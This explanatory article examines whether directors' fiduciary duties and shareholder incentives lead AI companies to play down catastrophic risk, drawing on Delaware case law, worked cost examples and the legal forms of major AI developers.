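# Duties to shareholders and whether they lead AI companies to play down catastrophic risk

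## What directors owe shareholders, and what playing down a risk would mean

A company's directors owe legal duties to the company and to its shareholders, the people and funds that own it. Shareholders mostly want profit. Lawyers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether these duties, or the financial incentives around them, lead AI companies to say less about catastrophic risk than they know or believe. Catastrophic risk means the chance of mass death, humans losing control over AI, or comparable harm.

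The disagreement matters because outsiders learn much of what they know about the most advanced AI systems from the companies that build them. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) observes that society relies heavily on these developers to discover, understand and reduce the dangers of their own work. If the way companies work makes developers less candid, regulators and the public have few other sources of information.

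### Who runs a company, and for whom

Shareholders give a company money in return for shares, which entitle them to whatever is left once the company has paid everyone else, and usually to a vote. They elect a board of directors, and the board hires the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), who run the business day to day. One person can be a shareholder, director and officer at once, as founders often are. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this arrangement as owners delegating to managers. The obvious risk is that managers may become careless or enrich themselves at the owners' expense.

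Under company law, directors owe shareholders fiduciary duties. H2O's *Introduction to Fiduciary Duties* (2024), from an open-access law casebook, summarizes a fiduciary duty as an obligation to "look out for the best interests of the other person". Most of the argument about AI companies refers to the law of Delaware, where many large US companies incorporate. Directors and officers there owe the company and its shareholders duties of loyalty and care. H2O's *Fiduciary Duties* adds that controlling shareholders also have fiduciary duties, which may matter in an industry with many powerful founders.

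Loyalty means acting in good faith for the company and keeping one's own interests out of it. A director who steers a contract to a relative's firm on poor terms breaches this duty. So does one who has the company break the law to raise profits, which the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* explicitly rules out. Directors must also make a good-faith effort to see that the company has policies for obeying the rules, and that managers follow them. Skadden's *Directors’ Fiduciary Duties* (2020), a law firm's guide, lists oversight and disclosure among the duties that fall under loyalty and care.

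The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before deciding. Courts ask how long the directors had with the material, how critically they read it and whether they took expert advice, not whether their decision turned out to be right. The standard is gross negligence, so judges step in only where directors fell drastically short of what a careful person in their position would do. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from personally paying damages for breaches of care, but not of loyalty. Under the business judgment rule, courts also presume that an informed, good-faith decision by directors without a conflict of interest should stand.

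According to the State of Delaware, directors have wide discretion over how the company seeks profit, but must consider which legal and ethical course will bring the best outcome for stockholders. These duties don't quite amount to an order to maximise profit. The view that directors must, or at least should, run a company for its shareholders' financial benefit is called shareholder primacy. Much of the dispute is about how far Delaware law imposes it.

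### Two duties with the same name

"Duty of care" has a second meaning, which popular versions of the argument often get wrong. Under tort law, the law of injuries, everyone must take reasonable care not to hurt other people or damage their property. A company owes this duty "to everyone foreseeably put at risk by its activities" (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*), including people who are neither customers nor shareholders.

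Suppose engineers warn a board that a new model could help an attacker take down a regional power grid. The directors read the test results, question the engineers, pay for an outside opinion and decide in good faith to release the model with some safeguards. An attacker then uses it to take down a grid, and people die. The directors have very likely met their duty of care to the company, because they informed themselves and deliberated before deciding. The company may still lose a negligence suit from the victims' families if a jury finds that a reasonable developer would have built better safeguards or held the model back. Conversely, a board that approves a merger in ten minutes without reading the papers may breach its duty to the company even if the merger injures nobody outside it.

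Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, has put the popular argument bluntly. CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on corporate responsibility* quotes him from a 2026 episode of the Big Technology Podcast as saying that, "as I understand it", companies have a duty to try to maximise profits for shareholders, as opposed to being "legally required to not wipe out" human beings. This contrast is legally wrong, because a developer that carelessly kills people is liable to their estates or families, whatever its directors owe to shareholders.

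A stronger argument is that injury law mostly works after the harm, which is too late if the harm is human extinction and nobody is left to sue. It also cannot take more from a company than the company has. In Ramakrishnan's example, a developer worth less than a trillion dollars can release a model in a way that carries a 1% chance of doing a trillion dollars of damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% chance of doing five trillion. If the law made it pay for all harm regardless of how careful it had been, either disaster would ruin the developer, so it would have no financial reason to pick the safer release. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule does somewhat better, because extra precautions might persuade a jury to let the company off.

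The duty to the public can also give a company a reason not to disclose risks. A company is generally liable only for harms it could have foreseen, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that when AI companies acknowledge the possibility of serious misuse, they help to show that it was foreseeable. A frank warning can therefore become evidence against the company that issued it. Ramakrishnan expects the threat of lawsuits to discourage developers from investigating new risks as well as from disclosing them. So a general counsel might advise silence because of injury law, even if directors owed shareholders nothing.

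### A legal duty and an incentive

If directors breach a legal duty, a shareholder can sue, and a judge can award damages or sometimes block the decision. An incentive is a reward or penalty that people respond to even if no court enforces it. A chief executive whose wealth is mostly company shares has a strong incentive to keep the share price up from day to day, but no judge will hold that executive liable merely because an honest announcement lowered it.

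Hinton has made both kinds of claim, one about law and one about money. Fortune (2023) reported his remark that Google is "legally obliged to maximize utility for its shareholders". In Fortune (2025) he said of the companies' owners that "what's driving the research is short-term profits", which could be true even if the legal claim were false. The remedies also differ. A legislature can rewrite a duty, and a company can adopt a legal form that alters it, but neither step does much about the pressure from a share price or from employees who hope to get rich.

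*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, recounts how OpenAI's board, then the board of a nonprofit, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors owe their duties to its charitable purpose. Employees, many of them with a stake in future profits, threatened to leave for Microsoft, a major investor, and Altman was back within days. The people with money at stake prevailed, apparently without any duty to shareholders being involved. The dispute was about who controls OpenAI, though, and not directly about what it tells the public.

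What directors believe about the law can also affect their behaviour, even when they are mistaken. The same chapter reports an argument by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales that boards choose profit partly because they think they have a duty to maximise shareholder value. If a board keeps quiet because it wrongly believes a court would punish it for speaking, an accurate account of Delaware law will not describe the board's behaviour, though it might help to change it.

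### What counts as playing down a risk

A company plays down a risk when it says less about a danger, or says it later or more softly, than its own knowledge or beliefs support. A developer that sincerely believes its models are harmless, and says so, is not playing down a risk, even if it is badly wrong.

Suppose a developer's tests show that a new model gives a beginner real help in making a dangerous virus. The developer could play down this risk in several ways. It could stay silent, leaving the result out of its system card, the report that developers publish on a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. It could soften the wording, changing "serious help" in an internal memo to "modest gains on some biology tasks" in the published version. It could publish the full finding late, three months after the model went on sale. It could withhold research by refusing to let its scientists publish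 a paper on how the ability arises. It could restrict its staff, for instance by making a departing researcher choose between keeping valuable shares and being free to criticise the company. Or it could deny the problem by having a spokesman tell a newspaper that the model poses no such danger.

A company can have good reasons to withhold or delay information about a risk. It would be unwise to publish exactly how to get a virus recipe out of a model, and a test result may need checking before the company announces it. A company plays down a risk only if it leaves the public believing the risk is less serious than the company itself thinks it is, and the charge is much stronger if commercial motives explain the difference.

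Playing down a risk is hard to prove because it requires showing that a company believed the risk was greater than it said. Its statements are on the record, but the evidence of what it believed is spread across memos, test logs and people's memories, and those people may disagree. The safety team may put the chance of disaster at one in ten and the chief executive at one in a hundred, while the sales director may never have thought about it. If the most worried employee's estimate counted as the company's belief, almost any company would be found to have played down the risk.

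Lawsuits can help reveal what a company knew about a risk. Ramakrishnan notes that investigations by injured people and their lawyers have probably helped to expose dangerous products and conduct in other industries. The first suits against AI developers already allege such conduct. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI rushed a chatbot to market over the objections of some of its safety researchers. No court has to accept that allegation, and most such claims settle before judgment, which can end a case without the public learning who knew what.

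The definition also misses companies that don't test. A company that never runs the virus test has no finding to soften or withhold, so judged against what it knows, it counts as candid. Yet the public is worse off than if the company had run the test and reported the result vaguely. Fear of liability may discourage testing as well as disclosure, so a clean disclosure record is reassuring only if the company also looked for risks.

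### The companies and their legal forms

Directors' duties differ among the six US companies in the table. Four are ordinary companies. The other two, OpenAI and Anthropic, are public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and a public purpose written into its charter.

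| Company | Legal form | Shares, as of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet (owner of Google) | Ordinary company | Listed |
| Microsoft | Ordinary company | Listed |
| Meta | Ordinary company | Listed |
| SpaceX, merged with xAI | Ordinary company | Listed since June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation | Not listed; announced a confidential filing in June 2026, with the listing since pushed to 2027 |
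| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation | Listed since November 2026 |

In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis illustrates the difference with Elon Musk's 2022 purchase of Twitter. Gadinis said that even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to police public debate, refusing his offer would have breached their duties because the price was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have weighed the other considerations. Ortutay also points out that the few public benefit corporations already on the stock market, such as the eyewear seller Warby Parker, are far smaller than the two AI companies, so they provide little track record.

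Ruwitch (2026) reported in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO* that the company's share sale was the largest to that date. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that Anthropic's, five months later, was larger.

OpenAI's position is the least settled. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* says that a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, written by critics of the company's restructuring, acknowledges that one of the restructuring's terms requires directors to put the charitable mission ahead of shareholders' interests in safety and security decisions. CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO* reports that in June 2026 the company announced it had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration statement a company files with the US securities regulator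 before first selling shares to the public. The company added that some things it wanted to do were "likely easier as a private company", but didn't say which.

By September, OpenAI had delayed its listing. *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) reported the delay as public fears about AI disasters were rising, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) quoted Altman calling it an "ill-advised moment to go public".

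### Five views

There are five main views of how shareholders and their money affect an AI company's candour, and a person can consistently hold more than one. The most familiar is that the duty to shareholders pushes directors to keep quiet, because a frank warning could cost the owners money. The opposing view is that the law leaves directors free to warn, since courts rarely second-guess an informed board that decides candour is good for the company. Some lawyers go further and argue that the law punishes concealment, so a company that hides a serious danger runs a larger legal risk than one that admits it. A fourth view is that the pressure is financial rather than legal, because share prices, pay, fundraising and competition reward reassurance however a court would rule. Some sceptics think the worry is backwards, because AI companies gain from warnings that make their products sound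 terrifyingly powerful.

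## The view that the duty itself pushes companies to stay quiet

This view starts from directors' duty to use the company's money and influence to benefit its shareholders. A public warning about a catastrophic danger will probably cost those shareholders money, because customers may hold off buying, investors may ask for better terms, and injured people's lawyers may quote the warning in court. If the warning makes an accident less likely, most of the benefit goes to people who own no shares. So even a conscientious board with no greedy or dishonest directors will warn less than the public would want, and it will say nothing if a warning would cost the company more than the company would gain.

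Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders, such as pollution, an externality. On this view, catastrophic risk is also an externality, and staying quiet about it is more profitable. A selfish director would stay quiet anyway, but the duty to shareholders supposedly makes a public-spirited director do so too, because the money at stake belongs to other people.

### What courts have told directors

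The most famous authority is the Michigan Supreme Court's *Dodge v. Ford Motor Co* (1919). The Ford Motor Company made almost $60 million in profit in its 1916 financial year and held nearly $54 million in cash and bonds. Henry Ford, who owned 58% of the shares, announced that the company would stop paying special dividends, which had come to $41 million over about four years. It would instead spend the money on a much larger plant and cut the price of a car from $440 to $360, although it could sell every car it made at the old price. The court put the lost revenue at $48 million or more. Ford said he wanted to employ more men and "spread the benefits of this industrial system". John and Horace Dodge, who owned a tenth of the shares, sued for a dividend.

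In Dodge v. Ford Motor Co. (1919), the Michigan Supreme Court ordered the company to pay its shareholders a special dividend. The court wrote that companies like Ford exist "primarily for the profit of the stockholders", and that directors may choose the means to that end but may not substitute a different end. It accepted incidental generosity, such as building a hospital for workers, but not "a general purpose and plan to benefit mankind at the expense of others". Yet the court refused to stop the company's expansion, even though Henry Ford gave the same public-spirited reasons for it, because the bigger business might eventually prove profitable and "judges are not business experts".

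Roe (2021) describes *Dodge v. Ford* as a case law schools regularly teach and one of the core authorities for shareholder primacy. Rhee (2023) is more critical, writing that the court "gratuitously remarked" its famous sentence. Delaware's judges don't have to follow the decision, because it is a Michigan case.

In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), the Delaware judge Travis Laster recounts *Revlon* (1986), in which the cosmetics company Revlon resisted a takeover by Pantry Pride. As part of its defence, Revlon bought back 10 million of its shares, paying mainly in notes, a form of company debt. The notes then fell in value. When Pantry Pride raised its bid to $56.25 a share, Revlon's board agreed to sell to the private equity firm Forstmann Little for $57.25, on terms that made further bidding difficult. The board favoured this deal partly because Forstmann had promised to support the price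 of the notes.

The Delaware Supreme Court held that the directors had breached their duty of loyalty. A board may look after lenders or workers, it said, "provided there are rationally related benefits accruing to the stockholders". Treating lenders well can help a company borrow later, for instance. But once the directors had decided to sell Revlon for cash, its stockholders would not share in any later benefits, so the directors' job was to get them the best price. The same reasoning explains why Gadinis thought Twitter's board had to accept Musk's offer. It probably also means that the board of an ordinary AI company being sold for cash could not favor a lower bidder for its better safety team.

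A Delaware court applied the underlying principle in *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), a case that did not involve the sale of a company. The classified advertising site craigslist charged nothing for most of its listings. Its founder, Craig Newmark, and its chief executive, Jim Buckmaster, together owned more than 70% of the shares, and eBay owned 28.4%. After eBay started a competing service, the two men adopted a "poison pill", a takeover defence that in practice stopped eBay from selling its stake as a single block. They said they wanted to make sure craigslist's public-service culture would survive after they died.

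Chancellor William Chandler admired the wish of craigslist's two controlling owners to serve communities, but he struck down their poison pill. He found that they had wanted to punish eBay. He also held that directors could not use a pill to defend a policy of openly declining to maximise the company's value for its stockholders. "The 'Inc.' after the company name has to mean at least that," he wrote. Nobody could have objected if the two men had owned all the shares, but they had taken millions of dollars from eBay, which was a minority stockholder. The ruling matters for AI companies because founders often control them, and majority control did not free craigslist's owners from their duty to the minority.

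Strine (2015), in *The Dangers of Denial*, stated the general rule while serving as chief justice of Delaware. Directors have wide discretion, but within it they must make "stockholder welfare their sole end", and may help other people only as a means to it. Strine was criticising advocates of corporate responsibility who, in his view, pretended that directors were already free to pursue social goals for their own sake. He thought strong regulation would protect workers, consumers and the environment far better. Strine (2024) still "passionately" agrees with the reformers about what the law ought to be, but disagrees with them about what it is, and fears that confusing the two will delay reform. If he is right, people who want AI companies to give costly warnings should ask legislators to require them rather than rely on directors to volunteer them.

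### Shareholders who own the whole market

However, a board that served its shareholders' interests might warn the public about catastrophic risk. Most of a large company's shareholders also own shares in many other companies, so an AI catastrophe that wrecked the economy would cost them far more than one bad investment.

James McRitchie, a Meta shareholder, took a version of this argument to court. Institutional investors held 75% of Meta's publicly traded shares, and the law requires many of them to diversify. McRitchie argued that their returns follow the economy as a whole, so directors who owe duties to "stockholders" must consider what is good for the economy. He cited press reports based on leaked documents that Meta had put user engagement ahead of teenagers' mental health and had failed to do much about vaccine misinformation. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, had about $67.6 billion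 in Meta shares and gained from whatever raised Meta's own value, which McRitchie called a conflict of interest.

The directors did not deny that they ran Meta for its own value, but argued that Delaware law required it. Laster agreed and dismissed the case in April 2024. Delaware directors owe duties to "the corporation and its stockholders", and he read "its" to mean that the duty covers stockholders only as investors in that company. He drew support from *Revlon*, where the Supreme Court would not let directors look after noteholders as noteholders, even though all of them had been stockholders a few weeks earlier and some probably still were. Under Laster's reading, a director need not consider a stockholder's interests as a "diversified investor, employee, customer, or participant in the economy", or, presumably, a stockholder's interest in surviving a pandemic.

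Laster took externalities seriously but thought company law was "the wrong tool for the job". Companies that disliked stricter Delaware law could incorporate in another state. A duty to investors' whole portfolios might also do harm, since investors who own shares in every competitor in an industry profit when all the companies raise prices. Companies that like McRitchie's idea can write it into their charters. Otherwise, Laster wrote, governments should restrain externalities by regulation, and Delaware law supports such regulation by forbidding directors to break the law for profit, even when the fine would cost less than complying.

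This last point limits the argument for silence to warnings that the law leaves optional. If a statute requires an AI company to disclose a danger, its directors cannot cite their duty to shareholders as a reason to hide it. Even for optional warnings, *McRitchie* settled what a shareholder can force a board to do, not what the board may choose to do. *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* (2024) calls the result unsurprising but criticizes the opinion's broad wording for casting doubt on what boards remain free to do.

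### A $10 billion warning

A made-up example shows why shareholders might prefer silence. An AI company is worth $500 billion, and its system has a 2% chance of causing an accident that costs $5 trillion. A public warning could lead customers and governments to take precautions that would cut the chance to 1%, but it would cost the company $10 billion in lost business.

| | Society | Shareholders |
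|---|---|---|
| Loss if the accident happens | $5 trillion | $500 billion |
| Expected loss without the warning (2%) | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| Expected loss with the warning (1%) | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Gain from the warning | $50 billion | $5 billion |
| Cost of the warning | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Net result | $40 billion better off | $5 billion worse off |

The shareholders' column is so much smaller because they can lose only what the company is worth. Victims cannot pursue them personally for the other $4.5 trillion. (The $10 billion cost to society is, if anything, too high, since some of the lost business would go to competitors.)

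More generally, suppose a warning costs *C* and lowers the chance of an accident by *p*. The accident would do harm *H*, and the company is worth *V*. Society should want the warning if *pH* is greater than *C*, but shareholders gain from it only if *pV* is greater than *C*. With these numbers, society should want any warning that costs between $5 billion and $50 billion, but shareholders would lose money on it.

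The economist Steven Shavell called the underlying difficulty the "judgment proof problem" in a 1986 article. People are judgment proof if they cannot pay what a court might order them to pay. Ramakrishnan's developer, with its two risky ways to release a model, is an example.

None of this depends on fiduciary duty, because the sole owner of a $500 billion company would face the same figures. But that owner could choose to lose $5 billion to make the world safer, and nobody would have standing to complain. Directors with outside shareholders would be giving away other people's money, and *eBay* suggests they need to be able to point to some return.

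The example's conclusion is quite sensitive to the cost of the warning. If the warning cost $4 billion instead of $10 billion, shareholders would come out ahead, and a board that followed its duty to them would issue it. The company's size matters too. If the company were worth $1 trillion and the warning still cost $10 billion, shareholders would break even, though a bigger company probably has more business to lose. The warning's effectiveness matters less than one might expect, because even a warning that removed the danger completely would save shareholders only $10 billion, just enough to cover its cost.

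The example also assumes that the accident would certainly destroy the company. If victims could not prove who had caused it, or a government rescued the company, shareholders would have even less reason to want a warning. Investors with broad portfolios have more reason to want one, and would favour it if the accident would cost their portfolios more than $1 trillion in total, a fifth of the damage. Under *McRitchie*, however, directors have no duty to consider investors' losses outside the company.

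Fining the company after the accident for having kept quiet would not change the shareholders' incentives, because they would already have lost everything. To work, a penalty would have to come before the accident or fall on the directors personally. Human extinction would also take the value of the shares to zero, so a board that looked only at share value would treat it as no worse than bankruptcy.

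### The warning as evidence

A frank warning can lose a company business, and the legal cost could be just as important, because the warning helps injured people show that the company could have foreseen the harm.

Suppose that in the example, without a warning, there is an even chance that a court would hold the company responsible for the accident, and that the company would survive if it won. The shareholders' expected loss is then half of 2% of $500 billion, or $5 billion. Now suppose that a warning halves the chance of an accident but makes the company certain to lose in court. The expected loss is 1% of $500 billion, which is also $5 billion. Shareholders therefore gain nothing from halving the chance of an accident, even before counting the sales lost because of the warning.

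In the prospectus that offered its shares to the public, Anthropic warned investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation", as Chakravorti (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. The filing also said that Anthropic's position on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*.

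This is good evidence that a leading AI company and its lawyers think candour can cost shareholders money, but much weaker evidence that this keeps anyone quiet. Anthropic had made the statements anyway, and it repeated many of the dangers in the prospectus itself. It is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must consider more than shareholders' money. Lawyers drafting a prospectus also tend to list every danger they can think of, likely or not.

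Silence may not protect a company much in court. Lawyers for injured people can demand internal memos and test results, and a memo predicting the accident would probably sway a jury at least as much as a press release saying the same thing. Silence helps most when the company never ran the tests and has few records.

### Where the view is weakest

None of these courts punished a board for warning the public about a danger. Ford's directors lost over a dividend, Revlon's over the terms of a sale, and craigslist's over a poison pill. Meta's directors won against a shareholder who wanted them to do more for the outside world. These decisions support a duty of silence only if a judge would treat a safety warning like Ford's refusal to pay special dividends. A judge could just as easily treat it like Ford's factory expansion, as a business decision that might pay off later and that courts should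 leave alone.

A shareholder who sued over a warning would also have a harder case than eBay did. Newmark and Buckmaster had to justify their pill because courts are suspicious of takeover defences. For an ordinary business decision, the business judgment rule puts the burden on the shareholder. The law professor Lynn Stout argued that this leaves little of the supposed duty to maximise profit. Chandler himself wrote that under that rule his court would not question a rational judgment that higher wages or charitable gifts eventually help stockholders. A board could likewise argue that a warning helps stockholders by preserving customers' trust or preventing a ruinous accident. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which looks at several common law countries, describes the duty to act in the company's best interests as "rarely enforced".

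The duty could matter most to a board that was frank about its reasons. Suppose the board in the example wrote in its minutes: "This will cost our shareholders $10 billion and save them $5 billion. We are doing it for everyone else." Ford and the craigslist owners told their judges something close to this, and a shareholder who sued over it might well win. The suit would probably fail if the board wrote instead that the warning would protect the company's reputation over the long term. Boards have lawyers to help them justify a warning this way, so the duty probably prevents few warnings that directors are determined to give. It might still stop a hesitant board, particularly one whose lawyers read the law as Meta's did.

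## The view that the law leaves directors free to warn

Courts have often said that directors should serve shareholders, but they almost never punish an honest board for choosing an expensive way to do it. Many company lawyers therefore think the duty to maximise profit is largely a myth in the daily running of a business. On their view, an AI company's directors could publish an alarming test result with little risk of being punished by a court, even if the share price collapsed.

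Lynn Stout gave the best-known statement of this view. In *‘Maximizing shareholder value’ is ill-conceived concept* (Los Angeles Times, 2012), she called the supposed legal requirement to maximise profit "pure myth". She argued that directors who don't use company money to enrich themselves "remain legally free to pursue almost any other objective", such as secure jobs for employees. But she agreed that companies often behave as if the requirement were real. In *The Shareholder Value Myth* (2012), she complained that professors, policymakers and business leaders "routinely chant the mantras" of shareholder value, and that this dogma drives executives to focus relentlessly on the share price.

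*eBay* suggests that Stout slightly overstated her case, at least for directors who openly reject profit as a goal. Few boards do that, and for the rest her argument depends on how much the business judgment rule protects them.

### How the business judgment rule works

A shareholder who challenges a business decision has to overcome the courts' presumption in the directors' favour. Bainbridge's textbook chapter *The Duty of Care and the Business Judgment Rule* quotes a Delaware Supreme Court list of ways to do this. The shareholder can show that the directors had a personal interest in the decision or weren't independent of someone who did, that they acted in bad faith, that no rational business purpose could explain what they did, or that they were grossly negligent in how they decided. The list doesn't include being wrong, or even ordinary carelessness, which would be enough to make a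 driver pay for an accident.

Some courts treat this rule as a lenient standard for judging a decision, while others won't judge the decision unless the shareholder first proves one of the faults on the list. Bainbridge illustrates the second approach with *Shlensky v. Wrigley*, a 1968 Illinois appeals court decision.

Philip Wrigley owned 80% of the company behind the Chicago Cubs baseball team, and was its president. He refused to install lights at their stadium, Wrigley Field, so the Cubs could not play home games at night. The company lost money every year from 1961 to 1965. In 1966 a shareholder, William Shlensky, sued to make Wrigley put up lights. Shlensky was a 27-year-old lawyer who owned two shares, according to a history by the Illinois Courts. He claimed that daytime games led to poor attendance, which caused the losses. He alleged that Wrigley believed baseball was a daytime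 sport and worried about the effect of night games on the neighbourhood, and that the other directors went along with him.

Shlensky lost without a trial. The court found no fraud, illegality or conflict of interest in the motives he alleged. It declined to decide whether Wrigley was right about the lights, calling that decision "beyond our jurisdiction and ability". It suggested that a director might properly consider the neighbourhood, since the company's long-run interest might require it, but it didn't require Wrigley to show that this was his reason or that daytime baseball had benefited the company. Bainbridge thinks the judges need not have discussed possible business reasons at all.

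An AI company's board could make a much better business case for a safety warning than Wrigley made for daytime baseball. It could say that hospitals and banks will pay more for AI from a company that admits problems, or that its best researchers will leave if it hides their findings. The board doesn't have to prove either claim. It needs only a reason that a rational person could believe, so a warning justified by long-run value will nearly always survive a court challenge.

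Courts have accepted weaker reasons. Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care* mentions a New York case in which American Express's directors also escaped liability, after giving up a tax benefit worth $80 million in today's money with no convincing benefit in return.

### What the duty of care demands

Directors can lose the rule's protection by deciding too hastily. The standard example is *Smith v. Van Gorkom*, a 1985 Delaware Supreme Court decision. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar-leasing company Trans Union, was nearing the retirement age of 65. Without consulting his board, he proposed a sale to the takeover specialist Jay Pritzker at $55 a share. He based the price on what a buyer could finance, not on what the company was worth.

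Pritzker agreed within days and demanded an answer by Sunday evening. On Friday, Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday without telling most of the directors what it was about. At the meeting, he spoke for twenty minutes. The directors had no valuation of the company and no written summary of the deal. The finance chief, who had heard of the offer only that morning, told them that $55 was at the low end of the fair range. They approved the sale after about two hours. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party for the Chicago Lyric Opera's opening, and neither he nor any other director had read it.

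The deal price was about 45% above the $38 at which the shares had been trading, and holders of almost 70% of the shares later voted for the deal. Nobody accused the directors of fraud or self-dealing. The Delaware Supreme Court nevertheless found them grossly negligent and held them liable for damages, because they had not informed themselves before approving the deal.

By the same test, a board that studies a safety finding carefully before publishing it has met its duty of care, even if the shares crash. The court also faulted Trans Union's directors for rushing when there was no "crisis or emergency", so a board that learned its model was already helping someone build a weapon could presumably decide in two hours without breaching that duty.

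Open Casebook describes *Van Gorkom* as the only case in which Delaware courts made directors without a conflict of interest pay damages for a breach of care. The price of directors' liability insurance rose sharply, and Delaware's legislature responded with section 102(b)(7) of its company law, which lets a company's charter exempt directors from paying damages for breaches of care. Such exemptions are now standard. Open Casebook calls it doubtful that a Delaware court would impose liability on the same facts today, even without an exemption.

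Delaware's *General Corporation Law* limits this protection. A charter cannot remove liability for disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or a deal from which a director improperly profits. It can protect senior officers as well as directors, but it cannot protect officers against claims brought by the company or on its behalf. A chief executive who announced an alarming result without checking it, and turned out to be wrong, would therefore be more exposed to liability than a director who made the same mistake.

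### A suit over a published warning

Suppose the directors of an ordinary Delaware AI company worth $500 billion learn from their testers that a new model can help a beginner make a dangerous virus. They question the testers, pay an outside laboratory to repeat the tests, and meet again to discuss the results. Then they publish the finding, without the instructions for making the virus, and postpone the model's release. The shares fall 12%, a loss of $60 billion, and a shareholder hires a lawyer.

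The lawyer would probably start by demanding the board's records to look for evidence of wrongdoing. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect records for a proper purpose, but a shareholder who wants to investigate wrongdoing must show some credible basis for suspecting it. A similar real case, against Disney, ended at this stage.

In 2022, Florida's legislature passed a bill limiting classroom teaching about sexual orientation and gender identity. Disney took no public position at first, which angered its employees and creative partners. After a special board meeting, Disney's chief executive publicly criticised the bill. Florida's governor retaliated by threatening the special district through which Disney governed the land around Disney World, and Disney's share price fell steeply. A shareholder, Kenneth Simeone, demanded records to find out whether the directors had put their politics ahead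 of the company.

In *Simeone v. The Walt Disney Company*, Will (2023) rejected Simeone's demand. Posner recounts in *Disney* that the judge wrote that Simeone was "critiquing a business decision", not describing wrongdoing. The board had weighed the governor's anger against the damage silence might do to morale, and it could rationally conclude that listening to its employees would build long-term value. The fall in the share price did not make the decision suspicious.

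The case is an imperfect guide because Simeone's claim had other weaknesses. A law firm with its own political agenda had recruited him, and Disney had already handed over the important board documents. But an AI company's warning about its own product is, if anything, more obviously a business matter than Disney's opinion about a school law. The shareholder in the example would probably lose too, because they would have little evidence besides the $60 billion.

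If the shareholder sued anyway, the next obstacle would be the board. The claim belongs to the company, which suffered the harm, and the board normally decides whether the company sues. To take over that decision, the shareholder would have to convince the judge that at least half the directors could not judge the claim fairly, for instance because they would probably have to pay damages themselves. A standard charter provision spares directors from paying damages for mere carelessness, so this argument would usually fail.

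A shareholder who got past this obstacle would still have to overcome the business judgment rule. Most directors own shares in their company, so these directors probably lost money along with the other shareholders, which makes it hard to accuse them of self-interest. They had also consulted experts and met twice. The shareholder might do better if a director had secretly invested in a competitor, or if the directors had acknowledged in the minutes, as in the $10 billion example, that the warning was bad for shareholders. A judge might call that bad faith, and then the charter would not protect the directors from damages.

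The shareholder would also have to prove that the warning caused the loss. Shlensky's complaint was weak on this point as well, since the Cubs' poor attendance might have been due more to their poor play. If the virus danger was real, the shares were arguably overpriced before the announcement, and at least some of the $60 billion would have disappeared whenever the truth came out.

The suit would therefore most likely end in a dispute over the records or over who controls the claim, before any judge had to decide whether the warning was wise. The company would still pay legal fees and get bad press.

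### Whether an unenforced duty is still a duty

Stout's critics accept most of this account of what happens in court, but they think she drew the wrong conclusion from it. Law & Liberty's *The Future of Shareholder Wealth Maximization* argues that the law requires managers to try to maximise shareholder value, though not to succeed. Judges excuse directors for a failed investment because the directors tried in good faith, but that doesn't mean the directors were free not to try. Bainbridge also believes directors have a duty to maximise shareholders' wealth, though he thinks courts should stay out of nearly all their decisions. Strine takes a similar view of the duty.

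In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the US Supreme Court said that modern company law does not require businesses to pursue profit "at the expense of everything else". This supports Stout's side only a little. The case was about religious objections to covering contraception in a health plan, and a single family owned the company, so no outside investor was complaining. And Delaware's courts, not the US Supreme Court, have final authority over Delaware company law.

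The disagreement rarely affects who wins a lawsuit, but it could affect what a conscientious director does. Suppose she believes a warning will help the public but slightly hurt shareholders, even in the long run. Stout would say she may vote for it, while Bainbridge and Strine would say she shouldn't, though a court probably wouldn't hold her liable if she did. If she believes the warning will help shareholders in the long run, all three would say she may vote for it.

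Research on AI companies has not settled the matter. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* is mostly about whether unusual company structures can withstand commercial pressure. *Directors' duties in the age of agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) studies companies that adopt AI and expressly excludes the developers of leading AI systems. Its account of how seldom courts question directors' strategy should apply to developers too, because the duty it describes is the same in every industry.

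### Other states and countries

SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, so a Delaware precedent would not bind a court hearing a dispute about its directors. Texas protects directors even more strongly. A 2025 statute wrote the business judgment rule into law for listed companies, and a shareholder suing directors must now show fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act outside the company's powers. Gross negligence is not enough, so Trans Union's directors would probably have won in Texas.

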